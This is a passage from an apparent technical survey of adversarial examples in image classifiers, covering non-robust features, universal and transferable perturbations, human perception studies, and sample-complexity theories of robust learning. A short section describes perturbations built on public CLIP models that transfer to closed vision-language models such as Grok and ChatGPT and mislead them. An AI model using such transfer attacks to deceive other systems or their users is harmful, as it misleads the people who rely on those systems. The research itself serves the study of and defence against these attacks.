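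Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) retested this robustness with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on such filtered images kept at most 18.9% accuracy under $\ell_2$ perturbations of 0.5, and about 12% under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255. Undefended networks typically score zero, so the choice of training images does affect robustness. But the adversarially trained filter itself is much more robust, so filtering the images does not replace adversarial training.

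### Training on images with the wrong labels

The second construction tests whether fragile patterns are enough for a network to classify accurately. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an undefended network assigned it a chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the whole dataset looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

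One version of the experiment assigned the target class at random. The other used a fixed rule, such as labelling every frog "horse" and every horse "ship". The fixed rule makes the test harder to pass, because a network that learned from the visible content would classify every new frog as a horse. It can classify new images correctly only by using what it learned from the perturbations.

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) repeats the experiment with other norms. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet categories into nine broad classes. On the other two datasets, random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

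| Source | Images | Norm | Random target | Fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | $\ell_2$ | 87.9% | 64.4% |
| Kumano and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 77.1% | 42.8% |
| Kumano and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 77.2% | 51.5% |
| Kumano and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_0$ | 54.9% | 16.8% |
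| Kumano and colleagues | MNIST | $\ell_2$ | 92.9% | 38.4% |
| Kumano and colleagues | MNIST | $\ell_0$ | 28.4% | 0.7% |

A network learned something about CIFAR-10 even from perturbations of only a few pixels. On MNIST with a fixed target, a network didn't learn from such perturbations, and its 0.7% accuracy suggests that it learned from the visible digits instead.

### Perturbations that don't teach the target class

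Six comments on the paper appeared in the journal *Distill* in 2019. Nakkiran's was the most direct challenge. He looked for perturbations that fool one network $f$ but not ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, trained on the same data from different random starts. For a target class $t$ and true class $y$, he minimised

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

These perturbations fooled $f$ nearly as often as ordinary PGD perturbations did, but almost never fooled a newly trained network. He then trained a network on images with these perturbations, using fixed target labels, and tested it on ordinary images. He measured how often it gave the true class and how often it gave the wrong class that would be expected if it had learned from the visible content of the training images.

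| Attack | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network | Trained network gives true class | Trained network gives shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

So an undefended network has adversarial examples that exploit quirks of that network. However, the second term of Nakkiran's formula also makes the other ten networks more confident in the true class. The perturbations may therefore add patterns of the true class, which would help teach the new network the shifted labels. The failure to learn the target class doesn't prove that the perturbations contain no useful patterns.

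He also built a task with no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.9 on this task. After a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 images until it fitted even the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

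In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful patterns. They claim that fixing overfitting and similar faults won't be enough, because standard attacks also exploit patterns that generalise. They add that networks trained with fixed targets follow the fragile patterns more than the visible ones. Nakkiran's PGD results support this for $\ell_2$, but for $\ell_\infty$ the shifted class was the more common answer.

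### Leakage, distillation and other objections

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the random-target version. Visible features start out unrelated to the random label, but the targeted attack also shifts them slightly towards the target class, and a network can learn from that shift. Goh attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to this leakage. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the fixed-target version controls for it, because the visible features in that version point strongly to the wrong label.

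Goh also pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that the definition counts the sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one as a useful non-robust feature. An attack on such a feature would change only the useless part. But a network trained on the resulting images with fixed targets would learn to link the unchanged robust part to the wrong class, and so would fail on ordinary images.

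Eric Wallace argued that the experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns by imitating another. He showed that networks can learn from wrongly labelled images even without adversarial perturbations by teaching one to recognise MNIST digits using pictures of clothing. Engstrom and colleagues accept the comparison. If the first network labels green images "frog", its mistakes teach the second to associate green with frogs, which also helps it recognise real frogs. They argue that this still supports their claim, because the second network wouldn't generalise if the features it copied didn't.

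The other two comments challenged the thesis less. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can classify images using only fine detail that looks meaningless to people, and urged researchers to study more kinds of robustness. Reiichiro Nakano found that robust networks are better at transferring the style of one picture to another.

Li and colleagues ask whether patterns that help only with classification should be called features. They built robust and non-robust datasets with the filtering method, then trained networks on them in four ways. Besides ordinary training with labels, they used three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. To measure how useful the learned features were, they trained a linear classifier on each network's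 internal activity and scored it relative to training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust dataset scored 0.645 with labels but only 0.074 with contrastive learning.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training, because methods that train without labels score poorly when they learn from these features. But the comparison puts faint patterns at a disadvantage. An image in the non-robust dataset looks like its random starting image, so a method that never sees labels will probably learn the visible content and retain little of the faint pattern. The low scores show that the patterns are of little use for other tasks, but the patterns could still predict the label.

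### Why can a network learn from perturbations?

A linear classifier is enough to show the mechanism. Gradient descent adds multiples of the training images to the weights, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, so the weight vector $w$ is a weighted sum of the training images. An attack towards class $t = \pm1$ adds $\varepsilon t\, w/\|w\|_2$. If a second classifier starts from zero and trains on the perturbed images with the labels $t$, its first step is proportional to

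$$\sum_n t_n\Big(x_n + \varepsilon t_n \frac{w}{\|w\|_2}\Big) = \sum_n t_n x_n + N\varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}.$$

When the targets are random, the image terms mostly cancel, but the perturbation terms add up along $w$. For 50,000 images the size of CIFAR-10's, with their average subtracted, the image terms sum to a vector of length about 3,100. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the perturbation terms sum to one of length 25,000. The second classifier therefore recovers the first one's weights, even though each perturbation is tiny.

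Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a version of this for networks with one very wide hidden layer, whose weights hardly move during training. With a simple linear loss, the perturbation of image $x_n$ is parallel to

$$\sum_k y_k\,\Phi(x_n, x_k)\,x_k$$

plus a small remainder. For ReLUs, $\Phi$ is the probability that a random hidden unit is active on both images, so similar images count for more. The second network then agrees with the first on any input that is far enough from the boundaries of two simplified classifiers, provided that those classifiers agree with each other. The theorem needs no assumption about the data, but the required width grows with the square of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that is about nine million hidden units, before counting logarithmic factors and training time. A width of about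 100 was enough in their experiments on Gaussian data.

Their earlier theorem applies to networks of any width but requires the training images to be almost perpendicular. With 50,000 images of equal length, no two can have a cosine similarity above 0.000007, while random vectors with 3,072 coordinates typically have a similarity of 0.018. No photographic dataset of that size comes close to meeting this requirement.

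A network can learn from adversarial perturbations even when the data contain no real pattern. In one simulation, Kumano and colleagues trained a network on random points in 10,000 dimensions with random labels. A second network, trained only on other random points with perturbations taken from the first network, still gave 99% of the original points their assigned labels. The perturbations contained information about the labels the first network had memorised. In the image experiments, the evidence for real patterns is therefore the second network's good performance on test images neither network has seen.

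### Fragile patterns and off-manifold directions

The off-manifold accounts and the fragile-pattern account both concern directions in which images vary little. They differ on whether that slight variation predicts the class, and the fixed-target experiment can help determine whether it does.

In the Gaussian example with the score $x_1 + 200x_2$, suppose an attacker moves every point by 0.05 towards the other class and relabels it. The best classifier for the new data is $-x_1 + 300x_2$. It gives the visible coordinate the wrong sign, yet it gets 94.3% of the original points right because the second coordinate still predicts the class. In Tanay and Griffin's example, the second coordinate is unrelated to the class, so a classifier that relied on it would do no better than chance on ordinary data. The same applies to the leftover starting weights that Melamed and colleagues describe. If standard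 attacks exploited only such weights, the second network shouldn't reach 43.7%.

The dimpled manifold model offers a way to avoid this, since Shamir and colleagues expect the second network to learn nearly the same boundary as the first. On their account, the direction in which the boundary bends at each place carries information about the class, but height above the manifold carries none in natural images.

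That explanation seems to require perturbed images to stay close to natural ones, so a network trained on perturbed pure noise should learn little about real images. Kumano and colleagues tested this using random target classes. Their networks correctly classified 28 to 33% of MNIST digits and 26 to 30% of clothing images, where guessing gives 10%. On CIFAR-10 they did no better than guessing, at about 10%. The MNIST and clothing results favour the view that the patterns exist independently of the underlying image. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't support this view, although Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for a network to learn from it. Superposition is another possible explanation if separately trained networks have similar overlaps between their features.

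Nakkiran suggests that the gradient has a part along the manifold, which carries features of the target class, and a random part that points off it. PGD follows both. His perturbations were meant to use only the random part, and they fooled the classifier at the usual limit of 8/255, though he didn't measure whether they left the manifold. If he is right, the fragile-pattern and off-manifold accounts describe different parts of the same perturbation, and an attacker could still use one weakness after the other was removed.

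### Do the same perturbations influence people?

If the patterns are real clues, people might be slightly sensitive to them too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* tested people who saw each image only briefly. In one condition they had to choose between two classes that were both wrong. They more often chose the class the attacker had targeted, whereas a perturbation that merely degraded the image would have favoured neither. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also found that subtle perturbations made for networks influence people's judgements.

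Other studies tested whether people can tell how a machine will label an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that they often can, for images that include television static, digits and photographs of objects. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement with the networks was weak and varied between people and images, and that some of it came from guesses based on colour and the few answers on offer. With better controls, agreement fell to nearly chance. These studies included images that look nothing like ordinary photographs, so they don't show whether people respond to faint changes in ordinary photographs.

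More recently, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to predict which images people would find hard to classify. It generated images near the networks' decision boundaries and used them to steer people's choices. Pairs such as frog and turtle, or crab and insect, worked best. This is evidence that some images are ambiguous to both people and networks, but an ambiguous image is different from a clear one with an invisible perturbation.

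*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used brain scans to study models that predict activity in visual areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Perturbations too faint for people to notice moved the predictions along brain-like directions in models based on robust networks, but not in those based on standard ones. This fits the idea that adversarial training removes patterns people don't use. But the study tested the models' predictions, and nobody yet knows how the brain itself responds to these perturbations.

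## Why does one perturbation fool many images and many models?

Networks that learn the same fragile patterns should make the same mistakes, so a perturbation built for one network should often fool another. This does happen, and researchers call it transfer. Researchers have also found universal perturbations, which can fool a network on most images when added unchanged to thousands of different ones. Neither property implies the other, since a perturbation might fool one network on every image but fool no other network, or fool every network on one image but fail on the next image.

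### How often it happens

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) made the original measurements of universal perturbations in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. For each of six ImageNet networks, they computed one perturbation from 10,000 training images and added it to 50,000 new ones. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10 grey levels out of 255, it changed the network's answer on 78% to 94% of the new images. That limit is 2.5 times the usual one for ImageNet today, but the perturbations were still hard to see. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the network's answer on more than 30% of new images.

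The perturbations also transferred. The table gives the share of new images on which the answer changed, for four of the six networks.

| Computed for | Tested on VGG-F | Tested on GoogLeNet | Tested on VGG-19 | Tested on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 47.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2% | 78.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| VGG-19 | 64.0% | 53.6% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 50.5% | 45.5% | 84.0% |

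Evidence on current models is more fragmentary. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images that were perturbed using public CLIP models and then misled closed production models. When given an original picture and its perturbed copy, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking both answered confidently that the two showed different people. Some of the perturbations were visible, including one in which a viewer can make out fragments of words and a figure resembling Elon Musk with a cigarette. Each perturbation was made for a particular image, so these results are evidence that perturbations transfer between models, but not that a single perturbation works on many images.

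In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) degraded the image descriptions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 by changing the images by roughly one grey level. They tailored each perturbation to one image and one model, so their results show that vision-language models are still fragile, but not whether the same perturbation works across images or models.

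Transfer rates also depend on the pair of models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared architecture mattered more for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data for another. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect differences between the two models rather than the robustness of the target.

### Boundaries that face the same way

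In a two-class linear classifier, every minimal perturbation lies along the weight vector, which is enough to explain universality. A single perturbation can push one whole class across the boundary, though it pushes the other class farther away. With $C$ classes, the directions perpendicular to the boundaries, called normals, are differences between weight vectors, so they span at most $C-1$ dimensions.

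In a deep network, the normal to the decision boundary changes from image to image. To measure this variation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the minimal perturbations of many images, scaled them to length 1 and computed their singular values, which measure how much the perturbations lie along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The singular values fell much faster than those of random vectors, so the normals lie mostly in relatively few dimensions. This result describes the dimension of the perturbations, not of the data. For example, a linear classifier has only one normal even if the images fill the whole space.

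They then drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 directions, out of about 150,000, and scaled it to 4% of the length of an average image. Adding it changed the classifier's answer on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space and 85% for the optimised universal perturbation.

By their estimates, the boundary is typically about 50 units from an image, while these vectors have length 2,000. If every normal lay inside the 100-dimensional subspace and the boundaries were flat, a random vector from that subspace would typically move an image about 200 units towards or away from its boundary. The image would cross the boundary about 40% of the time, close to the observed 38%. The agreement may be partly luck, since the same arithmetic predicts almost no success for random vectors from the whole space. They succeed more often than that, so some images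 must lie much closer to the boundary than is typical.

### Boundaries that curve around the images

In a follow-up, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, argue that shared normals explain too little. Suppose every image is at distance 1 from a flat boundary and all the normals lie in $m$ dimensions. They prove that some direction then changes the answer on a share $1-\delta$ of the images, if the attacker may move either way along it, at a length of at most

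$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}.$$

With $m = 100$ and 85% of the images, this is 110, but the actual universal perturbations were only about 40 times as long as the typical distance to the boundary.

Curvature can close the gap. Picture an image 1 unit from the boundary, in a decision region that fits inside a ball of radius 50. A sideways step of about 10 units leaves the ball, and so does a step the opposite way. If the regions around most images curve like this along the same directions, one perturbation works for all of them. Their second theorem assumes that the boundary has curvature of at least $\kappa$ along most directions in a shared subspace of $m$ dimensions. Apart from the share of directions that violate this, a perturbation of length

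$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}$$

is enough. The ball in the example corresponds to $\kappa = 0.01$, which gives a length of 33 for $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.15$. That is about the right size, but the curvature is chosen for illustration.

The experiments support the general idea. Just 100 CIFAR-10 training images were enough to find the directions along which a small network's boundary curved most towards the images. Random vectors from a small subspace of these directions changed the answer on nearly 85% of new images. If each image had only one flat boundary nearby, random vectors would change the answer on at most half of the images on average, because a vector and its opposite are equally likely and at most one of them crosses the boundary. There are many such vectors, which may be why extra training on universal perturbations helped so little.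 In the 2016 experiments, this training lowered the success rate of newly computed perturbations on VGG-F only from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the procedure brought no further gain.

### Counting directions at a single image

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured a different dimension, the number of mutually perpendicular perturbations of a fixed length that fool a network on one image. On MNIST, with perturbations of length 5, an average of 44 fooled one fully connected network, and 25 of those also fooled a second. For a pair of convolutional networks, the figures were 15 and 2.

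These numbers depend on the perturbation budget and the distance to the boundary, so they don't measure the size of a shared subspace. Tramèr and colleagues prove that at most $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can each have a component of at least $\alpha$ along the gradient. A flat boundary at distance $r$ therefore allows about $(\varepsilon/r)^2$ successful directions within a budget $\varepsilon$. At a distance of 0.75 and a budget of 5, a linear classifier with a single normal would also have 44, and halving the budget would leave 11. A perturbation of length 5 is more than half the length of a typical digit, so the count describes fairly large perturbations.

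A recent theorem has a similar limitation. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a network is linear around an image, the minimal perturbation lies in the span of the gradients of the class scores, which has at most as many dimensions as there are classes. But those gradients can differ from image to image, so the theorem doesn't show that images share a subspace.

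### When is a small subspace enough?

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, give conditions under which an attacker confined to a subspace $V$ still succeeds. They consider two classes, Euclidean perturbations and a score $f$, and estimate an input's distance to the boundary as $\hat r(x) = |f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$. The theorem concerns inputs from one side of the boundary and has three conditions:

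- For all but a share $\delta$ of the inputs, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient's length lies in $V$.
- For all but a share $\gamma$, the gradient has length at least $\beta$.
- The gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

For any budget $\varepsilon$ up to $\alpha\beta/L$, the share of inputs that the attacker can fool is then at least

$$\Pr\!\big[\hat r(X) \le \tfrac12\alpha\varepsilon\big] - \delta - \gamma.$$

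The natural choice for $V$ is the span of the leading directions of the gradients. If these directions account for a share $s$ of the variance of the gradient directions, the first condition holds with $\delta = (1-s)/(1-\alpha^2)$ for any $\alpha$ below $\sqrt s$. With $s = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, $\delta$ is 0.13. If all the gradients are long enough and every estimated distance is at most 1, an attacker with a budget of 4 can fool the classifier on at least 87% of the inputs. The attacker may choose a different perturbation within $V$ for each input, so the result concerns a single shared direction only when $V$ has one dimension.

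This guarantee is weaker when the boundary curves sharply, even though such curvature creates the vulnerability in the earlier theorem. The two results are compatible because the earlier theorem assumes that the boundary curves towards the images, while this one must hold whichever way it curves.

For neural networks, the theory covers those with random hidden weights and two-layer networks whose weights barely change during training. The result for random weights requires each layer's width to exceed a power of the logarithm of the largest width. For two layers that power is 80, so if the hidden constant were 1, equal layers would have to be more than $10^{215}$ units wide. The experiments are more useful. In networks trained to distinguish 0s from 8s, one gradient direction dominated the rest, and the fooling rate along it rose quickly as larger perturbations were allowed. Dohmatob and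 colleagues leave open the case of more than two classes.

Attacks restricted to random subspaces give a baseline. Godfrey found that PGD attacks with Euclidean perturbations follow the rule of Fawzi and colleagues, in which an attacker restricted to $k$ of $n$ dimensions needs a perturbation limit $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as large to succeed as often. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations the factor is $n/k$, so an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a limit 100 times as large. Success fell sharply only when the attacker had less than about 10% of the dimensions, although that threshold must depend on the perturbation limit.

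A perturbation along a single random direction in an ImageNet image must be about 390 times the minimal length to fool a classifier, by the Euclidean rule, while a universal perturbation must be about 40 times the minimal length. If the boundaries were flat, a universal perturbation would have to be only about ten times better aligned with the typical boundary normal than a random vector is, and its angle to that normal would still be more than 88 degrees.

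### Are these the directions in which images vary?

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found evidence that the shared directions carry information about the class, rather than being ones that images barely use. They kept only the images' components along the directions in which the decision boundary curves most. With a fairly small number of these directions, the network often classified nearly as well as before, while the flattest directions were of little use. The perturbations from several attacks were concentrated in the same highly curved directions. For example, adding a faint diamond pattern to CIFAR-10 images made the network label pictures of almost anything as "frog".

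This suggests that a defence can't simply discard the vulnerable directions. When Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet images to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, perturbations made for the original network succeeded 42% of the time instead of always. Accuracy also fell, from 58% to 48%. Making the perturbations ten times as long raised their success rate to 88%, though they were still only about 1.5% of the image's length.

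Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested the link by changing the data. They split images into wave patterns, from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency), and measured how far images were from the decision boundary when only a small group of frequencies could change. For MNIST and ImageNet networks, the boundary was close along low frequencies and far along high ones. For CIFAR-10, the distances were more even. When they trained new networks on images with the low and high frequencies swapped, the pattern for MNIST and ImageNet largely reversed, so the pattern comes mainly from the data and not from the architecture.

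They also trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with the higher frequencies removed. It became insensitive to those frequencies and lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on the original images. A network trained on the originals scored 27% on the filtered images, so it had been relying on fine detail. A few more passes through filtered images made that network insensitive too. If the sensitivity came from leftover starting weights, it should have remained, since the filtered images contain no high frequencies. But these networks are convolutional, and their small filters can change in ways that a fully connected layer can't.

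The ImageNet result can be true even if networks are fragile where the data hardly vary, though the two seem to conflict because photographs vary most in their low frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured distance in pixel values, and a high-frequency perturbation can be longer in pixel values and much larger relative to the natural variation at that frequency. An attacker can also combine high frequencies, which far outnumber low ones. The shared subspace therefore overlaps with directions that distinguish the classes, but nobody has shown that it coincides with the directions of greatest variance.

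### Which explanations predict transfer?

If informative directions in the data influence where the boundary forms, networks trained on similar data should have similar weaknesses. A simulation by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues supports this. Each point had a small coordinate, along which a single flat cut separated the classes, and a large coordinate, along which the classes alternated in bands. Networks almost ignored the small coordinate when its size was below 0.2 and used only that coordinate when its size was above 0.5. For a given size, the result was the same across random seeds.

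Tramèr and colleagues found that separately trained models have boundaries in similar places. For one MNIST network, the boundary was on average 1.64 away in the attack direction, and the boundaries of two such networks were only 0.32 apart. A perturbation that goes slightly past the first network's boundary will therefore usually fool the second. They also built a perturbation without using any model, by moving 3s and 7s along the line between the two class averages. A shift of length 4 cut accuracy from 98% to 39% for a linear classifier and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Their theorem about such shifts guarantees only that they work on some inputs, which is much weaker than these results.

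But attacks don't always transfer between models that are easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues added two pixels to each image of a digit, with the same sign for 7s and opposite signs for 3s. A quadratic classifier can use this clue, but a linear one can't. Both classifiers were accurate and easy to fool, yet attacks on one didn't work on the other.

The explanations differ in whether they predict that a perturbation will work on many images, transfer between models, or both. If adversarial examples come from useful but fragile patterns, they should transfer between models that learn the same patterns. If they come from superposition, they should transfer between networks that arrange their features alike. The dense mixtures of Allen-Zhu and Li predict both, because their direction doesn't depend on the particular network. Linearity makes a perturbation work on many images, but it predicts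 transfer only if the models also learn similar weights, an assumption that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) attributes to Goodfellow and colleagues. Normals or curvature shared across images within one network allow transfer but don't predict it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that two networks' most curved directions partly coincide, but their theorems don't explain why.

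Leftover starting weights could produce a universal perturbation, because the unused directions are the same for every image. But they don't readily explain why the perturbation also fools a separately trained network, which starts from different random weights. Overfitting to noise has a similar difficulty. Jetley and colleagues recount that Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks trained on different subsets of the data, which would contain different noise. Concentration of measure implies that each classifier has some mistake near most inputs, but doesn't explain why two classifiers' mistakes would lie in the same direction.

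Adversarial training seems to make perturbations less general across images but more transferable across models. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found that the perturbations for different images share far fewer directions in adversarially trained networks than in undefended ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations made for adversarially trained networks transfer more broadly to other models. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is loose. Their results fit the idea that robust networks respond to features that other models also use, and that these features depend more on the image's content.

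## If robust classifiers exist, why does training not find them?

If two images of different classes are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, no classifier can label both correctly under attacks of size up to $\varepsilon$, because the attacker can move both to their midpoint. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for such pairs in four datasets by finding, for each image, the training image with a different label that was closest in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

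| Dataset | Closest pair in the training set | Closest test and training image | Usual budget | Closest training pair, in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

Apart from a few mislabelled duplicates and very noisy images, any two images from different classes are at least three times the perturbation budget apart. A classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is therefore both accurate and robust. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who moves an image by less than 0.106 leaves it closer to its own class than to any other.

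Yang and colleagues conclude from this separation that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on these datasets, but separation doesn't show that anyone can learn the robust classifier from examples. Two photographs are far apart in $\ell_\infty$ if they differ a lot at just one pixel value, and almost any two do, even within a class, so the same construction would probably work for most images if the labels were shuffled at random. The construction also needs every image in each class. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier in pixel space, which gets many new photographs wrong.

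Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed the remaining possibilities. Learning a robust classifier might take too much data, or too much computation even with enough data, or perhaps nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Later work added the size of the network and the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to find as possible explanations.

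### Does robust learning need more data?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analyse two classes with labels $y = \pm1$ and inputs

$$x = y\theta + \sigma z,$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt n$ and $z$ is standard normal noise in $n$ dimensions. The noise level $\sigma$ is proportional to $n^{1/4}$, which makes a single training example enough for good ordinary accuracy. The classifier's weight vector is just the average of $yx$ over the $N$ training examples.

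Suppose $n = 3{,}072$, every entry of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, and $\sigma = 4.8$. After training on one example, each weight is the right value plus noise nearly five times as large. The errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up thousands of terms, so it still gets 99% of new inputs right. But an attack lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and the noise makes $\|w\|_1$ about four times $\|\theta\|_1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, robust accuracy is about 1%. Robust accuracy rises to roughly 95% with 10 examples and 99% with 14.

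In general, the averaging classifier needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt n$ examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no method of any kind can do much better, since robust accuracy is close to chance when

$$N \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt n}{\ln n}$$

for some constant $c$. The proof lets $\theta$ be random and asks what the training examples reveal about it. They give a best estimate of the class average. The attacker subtracts this estimate from one class and adds it to the other, after which the two classes look identical to anyone who has seen only those examples. One perturbation per class therefore works on many new inputs and against every learning method, so this simple model already has universal and transferable perturbations.

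The attack in the proof is allowed only if every entry of the estimate is within the budget. At the size of CIFAR-10 images, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the same noise, the largest entry is almost certainly too big even after one example, so the theorem rules out nothing. For 224 by 224 colour images, with the noise scaled to match, it rules out reliable robust learning from one or two examples but not from three. The figure of 14 examples in the calculation applies to averaging, and a better method might need fewer.

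The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1, and flips at random with a probability slightly below one half. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But rounding each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first can be robust after training on a single example. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer sharply reduced the number of training digits a network needed to be robust. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference.

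*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives an extreme case of the data argument, a family of tasks in which one small coordinate always has the same sign as the label. A linear classifier that uses this coordinate is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can reverse the sign. Larger coordinates also determine the label, through a function that differs from task to task, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for every task. Yet any learning method's robust accuracy, averaged over the family, is below 51%, because the training examples contain too little information about that function. Photographs are presumably easier, because the visible features of a frog do generalise to new frogs.

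### Evidence from training and test accuracy

Adversarial training succeeds on the training images and fails on new ones, as we would expect if the problem were too little data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images, although it classified 87% of unperturbed test images correctly. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

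Yang and colleagues found the same gap with several training methods. Standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 93% robust accuracy on the training images and 44% on the test images, under a ten-step PGD attack. Adding dropout narrowed the gap. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises changes in the network's output, dropout cut the gap on SVHN from 24 percentage points to 6. But most of this narrowing came from fitting the training images less well. Robust accuracy on those images fell from 82% to 69%, while on test images it rose only from 58% to 63%.

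Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn argue that data can't be the whole obstacle. Suppose that a finite list of $|\mathcal F|$ classifiers contains one whose robust error is at most $\delta$. Testing every classifier on the same examples, and keeping the one with the lowest robust error, gives an error of at most $\delta + \delta'$ with about

$$N \approx \frac{4(\delta+\delta')}{\delta'^2}\,\ln|\mathcal F|$$

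examples from each class. Because the list enters only through its logarithm, even an exponentially long list needs a number of examples that grows no faster than a polynomial in the dimension. For Schmidt's problem, the number is at most proportional to $n$.

A polynomial number of examples can still be very large. For instance, if we treat a network with ten million 32-bit weights as one entry in a list of all such networks, and set $\delta = 1\%$ and $\delta' = 4\%$, the formula gives about 28 billion examples. This is an upper limit, and real networks need far fewer examples to be accurate, but it doesn't rule out that a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 is too small. Testing every network on the list would also take too long to be practical, so even with enough data, there is still the question of whether a robust network can be found with a reasonable amount of computation.

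### Could robust learning be computationally infeasible?

For their main result, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn construct a task with enough data to learn a robust classifier but no efficient way to do so. The inputs look like Gaussian noise except in a secret low-dimensional subspace, where the two classes have well-separated distributions. An extra coordinate reveals the label, so a linear classifier is accurate, but a small perturbation can change that coordinate. Learning a robust classifier requires finding the secret subspace, which is hard because many averages of the two distributions match those of ordinary noise.

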